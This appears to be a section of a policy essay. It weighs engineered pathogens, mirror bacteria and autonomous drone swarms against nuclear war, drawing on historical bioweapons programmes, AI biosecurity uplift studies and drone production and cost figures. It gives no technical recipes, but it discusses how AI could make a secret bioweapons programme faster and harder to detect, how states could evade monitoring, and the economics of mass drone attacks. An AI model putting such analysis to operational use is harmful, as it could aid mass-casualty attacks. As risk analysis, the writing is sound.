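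The largest modeled nuclear war would immediately kill 360 million people, or 4.5% of 8 billion. A disease with R = 2 would kill more than that if about 6% of cases were fatal. To match the worst nuclear winter, which leaves about four in five people without food, 99% of cases would have to be fatal. The comparison of expected deaths therefore again depends on the soot from nuclear fires.

The model overstates the spread, since people who hear of a deadly disease stay at home and governments close borders. Even so, with R = 5, the model predicts that about 0.7% of people, or 56 million, escape infection. Like nuclear weapons, a pathogen could kill a very large number of people without causing extinction.

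Many biological weapons are not contagious. According to the US State Department's report on compliance with arms control treaties (2025), China reportedly weaponised ricin, botulinum toxins, and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia in a programme that ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. Of these, only cholera and plague readily spread between people. The harm the others can do is limited by the size of the arsenal, as it is with bombs, so evidence that a state has biological weapons is not evidence that it has one that could cause a pandemic.

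### Three pandemics

Natural pandemics show how much of a population a contagious disease can kill. The estimates below are rough, especially for the Black Death, because nobody in the fourteenth century counted the dead reliably.

| Pandemic | Share of people killed | Same share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | 30–50% of Europe | 2.4–4 billion |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1–5.5% of the world | 80–440 million |
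| Covid-19, 2020–2023 | 0.2–0.35% of the world | 16–28 million |

The range for influenza is wide because estimates of deaths run from 17 million to 100 million, in a world of about 1.8 billion people. For Covid-19, the low figure is close to the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the high figure includes later years.

If a new disease killed as large a share of the world as the Black Death killed of Europe, it would cause more deaths than any nuclear war without a severe winter. A natural disease has therefore already been deadlier, at least on one continent, than a nuclear war would be by most estimates. The last two pandemics in the table killed a far smaller share of people, and neither came close to threatening human survival.

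### Why natural pandemics are a poor guide

An engineered pathogen could be worse than anything in the table. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing people is often a side effect or even a disadvantage, because dead hosts infect fewer people. A weapons designer would instead be trying to kill people. Natural pandemics also usually start in one place in peacetime, while a wartime release could happen when hospitals are already full and governments have stopped sharing information.

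The fact that no pandemic has wiped out humanity offers little reassurance, because nobody would be left to record one that had. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that natural pandemics rarely cause extinction, but that record includes no engineered ones.

There are also reasons to expect an engineered pathogen to do less damage than its makers hoped. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out that a novel genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous. A highly destructive pathogen would probably need several other traits, and improving one may weaken another. Natural pathogens have gone through far more trials, in billions of hosts, than any laboratory could run.

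The pathogen would also keep evolving after its release. The variants that spread best would take over, whether or not they kept the lethality its designers wanted. No government can fully test how a disease would spread through human society without starting the pandemic, so even the pathogen's makers would be guessing at the death toll.

The Black Death is also a doubtful precedent because it struck people who had no antibiotics and did not know what caused the disease. Doctors can now treat plague, though they might have nothing ready for an agent they had never seen before. Past epidemics show that contagion can kill a large share of a population, but we cannot infer from them how likely an engineered pathogen is to do the same.

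### The Soviet programme

The best evidence that a great power could build such weapons in secret is that the Soviet Union did. It was one of three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. At about the time it joined, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical and biological research but secretly worked on weapons.

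The programme became the largest in history. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000. Estimates for the whole programme, including military laboratories, go up to about 60,000. These numbers depend heavily on the accounts of former insiders, who may have exaggerated, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme was enormous. It included contagious agents such as smallpox and plague, so at least one great power thought weapons that spread on their own were worth having.

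In April 1979, a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said publicly in 1980 that it suspected the facility, but it could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then investigated in Sverdlovsk and published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). They documented at least 66 deaths and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

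Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak was limited to people who had inhaled the bacteria. An equally small accident with a contagious agent could have started an epidemic.

Outsiders suspected the programme long before they grasped its size. The US government formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention in a report to Congress in January 1984. Much of the detail came from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. So for about fifteen years the Soviet Union hid the scale of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

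Iraq, the other well-known case, denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995, despite four years of some of the most intrusive inspections ever carried out. In 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had revived the programme and invaded the country, but found that no such programme existed. Intelligence agencies can miss a real biological programme or wrongly conclude that one exists, and a rival state has reason to fear both errors.

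### What the US government says about programmes today

In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the State Department assesses that two countries have offensive programmes and raises weaker concerns about two others.

| Country | US finding | Main grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the Convention | Kept the Soviet programme and is modernising its facilities |
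| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the Convention | National programme with the ability to produce agents for military use |
| China | Activities raise concerns about compliance | Military research on toxins, and no evidence that it eliminated its old programme |
| Iran | Activities raise concerns about compliance | Research that it could redirect to weapons if its leaders decided to |

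The finding on Russia matters most for a great-power war. The US State Department assesses that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military objectives. Russia is renovating a former Soviet centre for turning viruses into weapons at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. In its yearly declarations under the Convention, Russia has reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

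The finding on China is much more cautious. It concerns research with possible military uses, and its only claim about AI is that China could probably use public AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. That is a judgement about ability and would be true of almost any country with a modern scientific establishment.

These are the conclusions of a rival government, and the public version includes little of the underlying evidence. They also don't address whether any of these countries has a weapon that could cause a pandemic. A programme that produces poisons for assassinations, or anthrax for battlefield use, would count as offensive under the US definition.

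Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspectorate to check compliance. Members are supposed to exchange information about their biological activities each year, but this is a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it, and a little over 110 did so in 2024.

Disputes between governments show how little the existing procedures can settle. Russia accuses the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine denies. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information of any violation, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In November 2022, the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Such a dispute does not automatically lead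 to an inspection, because states first have to agree to hold one.

### What AI does for novices

Most research on AI and bioweapons is about whether a chatbot could help an amateur make one. That question is important for terrorism but has limited relevance to a war between great powers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

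The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

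AI was less helpful in the laboratory than one would expect from its scores on written tests. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial does not prove that AI is useless to novices. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and AI changes quickly.

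AI already makes a large difference to computer-based work. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. On a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Some researchers argue that the lack of hands-on skills, which held back the trial's participants, is less of a barrier than most experts assume.

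The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reflects the same uncertainty. It notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These results are a good reason for caution, but they do not show that the models provide such help.

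This evidence has little bearing on a wartime state programme. A government can hire people with twenty years of laboratory experience, so whether undergraduates can learn the basics in eight weeks matters little to it. The trial's null result gives no assurance about states, and if novices did far better in a future trial, that would mostly show that more groups could reach a level that great powers reached decades ago.

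### What AI does for a state with experts and laboratories

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help a state proportionally less than a novice, because the state starts with much more. They add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, secret data and automated laboratories. This seems right, and it means the danger would come from AI extending what experts can do.

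The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' tests of their models. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

This is one company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the most sensitive tests. It also doesn't cover what a government might do with a model it trained on classified data. Still, it is more relevant to great-power war than any study of novices. The first half of the finding is worrying even if the second half is correct.

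King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. AI had previously designed individual proteins and small groups of genes, but not the whole genome of a working virus.

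Bacteriophages cannot infect people, and the one used as the template has one of the smallest and best understood genomes in biology. A coronavirus genome is more than five times as long. According to Chan and colleagues, later work suggests that the models produce working viruses only when their designs stay close to known ones, and no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish. The published record would not include work by a secret programme.

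The experiment also points to a limit on weapons research. It succeeded even though about 95% of the designs failed, because testing a bacteriophage is quick, cheap and safe. There is no comparable test of whether a virus would cause a human pandemic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drug development among the fields that slow experiments would hold back, and finding out whether a pathogen works as a weapon is much closer to drug development than to designing a pathogen on a computer.

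Laboratory automation may weaken this limit a little. Chan and colleagues describe systems in which AI plans an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results improve the next design. These systems could make research much faster where tests in a dish or a machine are informative, but they could not show how an infection would spread through a city.

Safeguards on commercial models would do little to stop a great power. In one survey, 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of Evo 2, a leading DNA model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. A state could do the same or build its own model from scratch.

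AI might also make a secret programme easier to hide, which may be its most important effect. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the outside world learned about it largely because a few of them left. If AI and robots did most of the work, a government might need only a few trusted scientists, and there would be fewer people to defect and fewer buildings to notice. No one has measured this effect, but it follows from the same automation that makes AI useful in ordinary research.

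Governments could also use AI to look for violations. But INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warned in December 2025 that AI systems meant to strengthen verification of the Convention could also help states evade it. For instance, a state that knows what patterns a monitoring system detects can try to avoid producing them.

The evidence supports the claim that AI would make a state programme faster and perhaps smaller, but there is weaker evidence that it would make the weapons much deadlier. Making them much deadlier would require better predictions of how a pathogen behaves in human populations, the part of the problem with the least data. 80,000 Hours guesses that the existential risk from bioweapons is similar to the risk from nuclear weapons, "and possibly higher". It puts the nuclear risk at only about 0.01% over a century, so this is a fairly modest claim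 for an organisation that takes such risks very seriously.

### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists worry more about mirror bacteria than about any engineered virus. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and none is known to exist in nature.

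Chemists became interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as medicines. A whole mirror organism would also resist being broken down. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or fight it properly. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have trouble attacking it too.

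The group concluded that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in humans and in many animals and plants, and could spread through the environment. That combination distinguishes them from an engineered virus. People can isolate themselves from a disease that spreads only between humans, but isolation would help much less if the bacteria lived in the soil and also killed crops. If the biology works as the group fears, mirror bacteria could more plausibly cause human extinction than any contagious disease in the historical record.

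A mirror bacterium might struggle to spread, because many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat are handed and it could not use them. Adamala and colleagues argue that enough nutrients have no handedness for it to survive in many places, but outgrowing the trillions of well-adapted bacteria already there would be harder than surviving. Some immune defences do not depend on handedness and might still work against it. Testing this directly would require creating the organism, so the evidence comes from studies of mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria.

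The other main doubt is about timing. Adamala and colleagues thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Mirror of the unknown* that the prospect is remote and that broad restrictions would obstruct valuable work on mirror molecules. A technology explosion would shorten these timelines. Zhu's point about useful research is strong either way, and Adamala and colleagues also want work on most mirror molecules to continue.

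The disagreement is therefore mostly about where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror bacteria, or funding attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which earlier steps should also be off limits, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

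These measures rely on scientists and funders choosing to cooperate. They have a good chance of getting that cooperation in open research, where a living mirror cell offers little that mirror molecules do not. They would not bind a secret military programme. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover one, because it bans biological agents for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production", but the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while bound by the same treaty.

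## The view that drone swarms could kill on a nuclear scale

Unlike a pathogen, which multiplies after its release, every drone has to be made in a factory. Drones still appear on many lists of AI-era weapons because factories already make millions of them a year and software could take over the work of finding and attacking each victim. That work has always limited how many people an army can kill with small weapons.

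The worry is mainly about swarms of drones that coordinate with one another and are autonomous weapons, meaning they select and attack targets without a human choosing each one.

### Kallenborn's argument

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, made a detailed case for treating drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre. He starts by noting that the US government alone has used 20 different definitions of the term. Some list types of weapon, so they can't settle whether a new type qualifies. Others consider only the number of deaths, so they would also include a hijacked airliner.

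Kallenborn finds that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differ from ordinary ones in three ways: they can easily kill very large numbers of people, they cannot spare civilians, and they do harm in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation.

Swarms pass the first test because larger swarms do more harm. Ten small drones are not a weapon of mass destruction, but a government could add enough drones for the swarm to exceed any given death toll. Kallenborn thinks the main limit is the software that has to manage the information passing between so many drones.

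The second test depends on who picks the targets. If people approve every attack, a swarm is morally no different from any other long-range weapon. But people could hardly do this for tens of thousands of drones at once, so a swarm that large would probably have to choose its own targets. Its software would need to tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, and judge whether the person holding the rifle is a soldier, a farmer, or a wounded man whom the laws of war protect. Kallenborn thought in 2020 that no system could do this reliably in the near future. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually do it better than soldiers, because they feel no fear and don't need to fire to protect themselves. Kallenborn accepts that this may happen but replies that several of these advantages only matter once machines have something close to human judgement.

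Swarms fail the third test because they kill by ordinary means. He therefore draws the fairly narrow conclusion that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but drone swarms in general are not.

Numbers alone don't set drones apart, because almost any weapon can pass a threshold if a government makes enough of it. Factories produce billions of rifle cartridges a year, but nobody calls ammunition a weapon of mass destruction, because somebody has to fire each shot. Autonomy makes drones different because the number of pilots no longer limits the attack. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about such an attack, said that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

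Weapons of mass destruction also vary enormously in how many people they kill. In a 2021 article, Kallenborn wrote that drone swarms were unlikely to cause as much harm as "most other major nuclear weapons", but that 39,000 armed drones could do as much as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He seems to assume that each drone kills one person, since the low estimate of deaths at Nagasaki in his earlier study is also 39,000. The description of his talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction* likens swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and "potentially low-yield nuclear weapons".

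Kallenborn also expects swarms to be a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent has to work reliably, and there are many more defences against drones than against nuclear weapons. Swarms would be most effective against people with little protection, such as infantry and crowds of civilians, and he warns that they might appeal to a government intent on genocide.

### Why indiscriminate killing needs less autonomy

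In *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* (2026), Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that the technology for such attacks is nearer than most people think, and believes that it already exists or very nearly does. Choussat notes that people still pilot most of the small attack drones in Ukraine because battlefields are confusing. Friend and enemy can look alike, both sides use camouflage and decoys, and a pilot has to find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Choussat argues that an attacker who does not care which people die can ignore nearly all of this, so massacring civilians requires less autonomy than fighting soldiers does.

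In the second test, Kallenborn treats the inability to spare civilians as a defect that might persuade armies not to build autonomous swarms. But Choussat's argument implies that the worst version of the weapon could arrive sooner, because an attacker willing to kill civilians can drop the hardest requirement, which is sparing them. Machines able to kill crowds might then appear years before machines able to replace infantry.

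The logic is sound, but the claim about timing needs more evidence. Choussat cites separate demonstrations of the abilities a drone would need and says they only need to be combined. That can take a long time. Martin estimated that such systems would take about 15 years to go from concept to mass production. Choussat also acknowledges that governments have a reason to spend their money elsewhere, since a drone that can tell targets apart is more useful in most wars.

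His scenario is also much smaller than a nuclear war. Drones attack one city, killing many people at once, and many more die over the following weeks because it is too dangerous to bring them food or medical help. He thinks an attacker might prefer drones to a pathogen because the killing would stay within that city. An attacker would have to do this to hundreds of large cities to reach the 360 million immediate deaths of the largest modelled nuclear war.

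Choussat also does not expect great powers to gain much from autonomous drones, because they already have nuclear arsenals. A state without nuclear weapons, however, could gain a new way to threaten a superpower. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about rogue states and terrorism than as a claim about war between the United States and China.

### One drone per person in a hangar

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the much larger claim that a big aircraft hangar could hold enough lethal, self-guided, insect-sized drones to assign one to every human being. They infer that somebody could potentially build the drones quickly and in secret.

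Their footnote allows each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres and gives the volume as 16 cubic centimetres. It is actually 32. The corrected calculation for the footnote's ten billion drones is:

10,000,000,000 × 32 cm³ = 320,000 m³

The hangar in their example measures 76 × 180 × 19 metres, or about 260,000 cubic metres, so the drones would exceed its volume by a little under a quarter. Enough drones for the 8.2 billion people now alive would take up about 262,000 cubic metres, which would fill the hangar almost exactly and leave no room for shelves or gaps. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because anyone who could build that many drones could presumably store some of them in a second hangar.

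The argument's main weakness is that a lack of storage space has never been what stops people from killing everyone. A common military rifle cartridge takes up about 5 cubic centimetres, so one for each person alive would fill only about a sixth of the same hangar, yet nobody concludes that a secret stock of ammunition could wipe out humanity.

Manufacturing the drones would be far harder than storing them. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), more than 160 Ukrainian companies can together make a little over 8 million first-person-view drones a year. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Producing ten billion drones in a year would take about 1,250 times that capacity, and the factories and their suppliers would be much harder to hide than the finished drones. But Choussat notes that any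 government can say its drones are for civilian use or ordinary warfare, so it may be able to build the factories openly and conceal only their purpose.

Drone swarms are also limited by range. Insect-sized drones can carry very little energy, and even the larger ones in Ukraine operate mostly close to the front. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026) said that uncrewed systems had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, and that the next goal was 100 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 20 kilometres covers about a hundred-thousandth of the world's land outside Antarctica.

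The attacker would therefore have to get the drones close to people in almost every country before using them. Drones in a hangar are like warheads without missiles or aircraft to carry them, and the footnote's calculation leaves out the means of delivering them.

### What a drone for everyone would cost

A rough, illustrative calculation shows that such an attack is far from affordable at current prices. Choussat puts the price of a small attack drone at $500 and says that 75% of the drones manufactured today never reach their targets. At that price, one drone for each of 8.2 billion people would cost $4.1 trillion. If only one in four reaches a target, the attacker needs 32.8 billion drones, which would cost about $16.4 trillion.

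The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated world military spending in 2024 at about $2.7 trillion. The larger bill would equal six years of spending at that level.

| Price per drone | Cost of one drone per person | Cost if one in four reaches a target | Second cost compared with a year of world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4.1 trillion | $16.4 trillion | 6 times |
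| $100 | $820 billion | $3.3 trillion | 1.2 times |
| $10 | $82 billion | $328 billion | 12% |
| $1 | $8.2 billion | $33 billion | 1.2% |

At $500 per drone, no state could afford the attack. At $10, a great power could pay for it over several years, and at $1, so could many middle-sized countries. A technology explosion might plausibly cut the price of a simple machine by a factor of ten or more, so cost alone does not permanently rule out the weapon.

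The table understates the attacker's costs, though. The $500 drone has a short range and a human pilot, and full autonomy would add to its price. Long-range drones cost far more. Choussat describes the Shaheds that the United States has been intercepting over the Strait of Hormuz as "five-figure", meaning at least $10,000 each. One of those for every person would cost at least $82 trillion, or thirty years of world military spending, although each could kill more than one person. The table also assumes that every drone that reaches a target kills somebody, and it leaves out transport costs.

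Matching a nuclear war would take fewer drones than killing everyone. On the same assumptions, an attacker would need 1.44 billion drones, costing $720 billion, to match the 360 million immediate deaths in the largest modelled nuclear war. A superpower could pay that over a decade, but its nuclear weapons already give it the ability to kill that many people.

### The objection from cost and production

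In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, three researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, even by their low threshold of one million deaths across several regions of the world. Their central objection is that states can't produce enough swarms and have other weapons that could kill as many people at least as cheaply.

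Their strongest opponent on cost is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. He suggests that a small anti-personnel drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeed and transport doubles the cost, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, or $400 per casualty.

Maas and colleagues compare this with the price of nuclear weapons. A Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, costs about $48.5 million with three warheads. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so".

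The nuclear war modelled in the first section provides a comparison. At the Minuteman price, 4,400 warheads and their missiles would cost about $71 billion, or about $200 per death if they killed 360 million people immediately. Aguirre's drones would cost twice as much per casualty, and $500 drones with a one-in-four success rate would cost $2,000 per death, ten times the nuclear figure. These estimates exclude development and upkeep, which are especially expensive for nuclear forces. They also exclude deaths from famine. If the severe nuclear winter is realistic, including those deaths would bring the nuclear cost below $20 per death.

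Biological weapons might be cheaper still. Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 United Nations study that compared the cost of causing the same level of civilian casualties with different weapons. It estimated about $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $600 for chemical and $1 for biological. They rightly call these figures outdated, but the reason for the low biological figure still applies. An attacker has to pay for every drone but not for each new infection.

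They cite a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But they accept that an attack could pass their threshold if the whole commercial drone industry switched to weapons, because it sold about 5 million consumer drones in 2020.

They also consider several replies to their own argument. Each drone might kill more than one person, but then the supply of larger weapons for the drones to carry would become the limit. Prices might fall, although Alexey Turchin, a researcher they cite, thinks drones would have to cost less than $1 each for swarms to become a global catastrophic risk. The third reply, which has turned out to be the most important, is that states might increase production very quickly if they expected to fight an equal opponent and came to see drones as the key to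 winning.

### Production in Ukraine and Russia

That has now happened. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). At the 2025 rate, Ukraine made 2,000 drones in less than five hours. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Jane's forecast probably counted larger and more expensive aircraft and not every Ukrainian drone is an attack drone. Even so, anyone who used the forecast to estimate how many armed drones the world could build would have been too low by a factor of hundreds or more.

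Figures for 2026 need some care, because officials often quote what their factories could make with enough money.

| What the figure measures in Ukraine | Drones |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | At least 4 million |
| First-person-view drones for the army in 2025 | About 3 million |
| Independent estimates of production in 2026 | 5–6 million |
| Official production plan for 2026 | 7 million |
| Claimed yearly capacity | 10 million |
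| Claimed yearly capacity with more money from allies | 20 million |

The figure for the army comes from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025), and the independent estimates come from the Kyiv Post (2026), which also reported the claim of 20 million. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) attributes the 10 million to President Volodymyr Zelensky. In October 2026, the defence ministry said its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The Kyiv Independent's headline, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), presents this as growth in production, but the figure covers deliveries to one buyer, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%.

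Russia is probably producing on a similar scale. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make more than 7 million first-person-view drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). This is an estimate of an enemy's plans, and Ukraine has an interest in making the threat look large when it asks its allies for money.

If one drone in four kills someone, a million deaths would take 4 million drones, about as many as Ukraine made in 2025. At $500 each, they would cost $2 billion. Production therefore no longer keeps swarms below the threshold that Maas and colleagues chose, which undermines half of the objection. Limited range, limited autonomy and defences might still keep them below it.

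The objection is much stronger when the claim is that drones could kill on a nuclear scale. If Ukraine and Russia each make 7 million drones a year, together they would need about a century to make the 1.44 billion that could match the immediate deaths in the largest modelled nuclear war. Making one drone for every person on Earth, plus three spares each to allow for losses, would take them more than two thousand years.

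Those times assume current factory output. If automated factories multiplied output a thousandfold, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think they eventually could, the century would shrink to a little over five weeks and the two thousand years to a little over two years. The case for drones that kill on a nuclear scale therefore depends mostly on whether an industrial explosion happens. People who doubt that it will have little reason to rank swarms beside nuclear weapons, but current production shouldn't much reassure anyone who expects it soon.

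### What the casualty figures show

Drones cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Choussat puts their share at 80%, and commanders quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War* say up to 70 to 80%. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to first-person-view drones alone. A Ukrainian deputy minister also gave 80% in Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year*, but he was counting strikes, many of which hit vehicles or miss. All of these figures come at least partly from people fighting the war, but they all point to drones as the main cause of casualties.

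Drones can cause a large share of casualties without each drone being especially deadly. Ukraine claimed to have killed or wounded roughly 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. If first-person-view drones accounted for 60% of them, and Ukraine's army used all of the roughly 3 million it received that year, it needed about a dozen drones for each soldier killed or wounded. At that rate, even if every casualty died, attacking everyone on Earth would cost about $49 trillion rather than $16.4 trillion.

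This average is crude because many of those drones were aimed at vehicles and equipment. It also comes from attacks on soldiers who expect drones and have ways to stop them, so unprepared civilians would probably be easier to kill. But it is the best evidence available from a real war, and it suggests that Kallenborn's figure of one death per drone is far too high for any target with defences.

### How autonomous the drones are

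Most of these casualties are also weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because a person was flying the drone. Software sometimes takes over for the last part of an attack, after the pilot has chosen the target. Kallenborn has a separate term, "drones en masse", for large numbers of drones that are coordinated by people and not by one another. By his definition, most of the fighting in Ukraine involves drones en masse, so the war shows that armies can build and use drones by the million, but not that millions could fight without pilots.

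Some drones have reportedly operated with greater autonomy. A United Nations report in 2021 suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control, and Israel used a swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and strike targets. Some drones in Ukraine could in principle operate fully autonomously, but Maas and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish whether anyone has used them that way. Outsiders who see a drone hit somebody usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

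Forecasters have sometimes expected autonomous weapons to develop faster than they did. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. The question resolved "no", although the article describes it as a close call.

According to Choussat, the United States has spent millions of dollars in the Gulf fighting to intercept Shaheds that each cost a small fraction of that. This shows how a weaker country can use drones to exhaust a stronger one's expensive defences, but not that drones can kill on a nuclear scale. Shaheds are also long-range aircraft, a different weapon from the cheap, short-range drones behind the large production figures.

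### American and Chinese programmes

The United States, one of the two countries most likely to fight a great-power war with swarms, has so far made far fewer military drones than Ukraine. Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, puts US production at about 100,000 combat drones a year. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) describes a recent order under the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme for 1,320 drones from a Ukrainian company. The low numbers reflect what the Pentagon has chosen to buy more than what American industry could make in a long war.

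China's drone production is harder to judge. TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) gives typical estimates of about 2 million drones a year, mostly for civilian beginners. That looks low, because people around the world bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and Chinese companies dominate that market. China has a large civilian industry that it could turn to military production, and Maas and colleagues thought a mass attack might become possible under that condition.

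Swarms whose drones coordinate with one another have been much smaller. In 2016 the United States released 103 small drones from a fighter aircraft, and they flew in formation by communicating with one another. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed the system from commercial parts. Chinese companies had tested a swarm of 119 by 2020. The 3,051 drones in a Chinese record flight that Kallenborn mentions followed a programme written in advance rather than coordinating among themselves. American strategists were still discussing swarms of "scores or even hundreds" of vehicles when The Nation (2024) described their plans.

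Military ambitions have grown since then. The US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, and Britain has signed a deal with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. US Navy researchers were already studying how to fight with swarms of up to a million drones in 2020, though the Navy was far from having that many.

The small size of these tests is less reassuring than it seems, because Choussat's attack on a city would need much less coordination than overwhelming a warship or an air-defence battery. Thousands of drones that each attacked the nearest person could kill thousands of people, though they would not count as a swarm under Kallenborn's definition.

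## The view that states would not build or use anything worse than nuclear weapons

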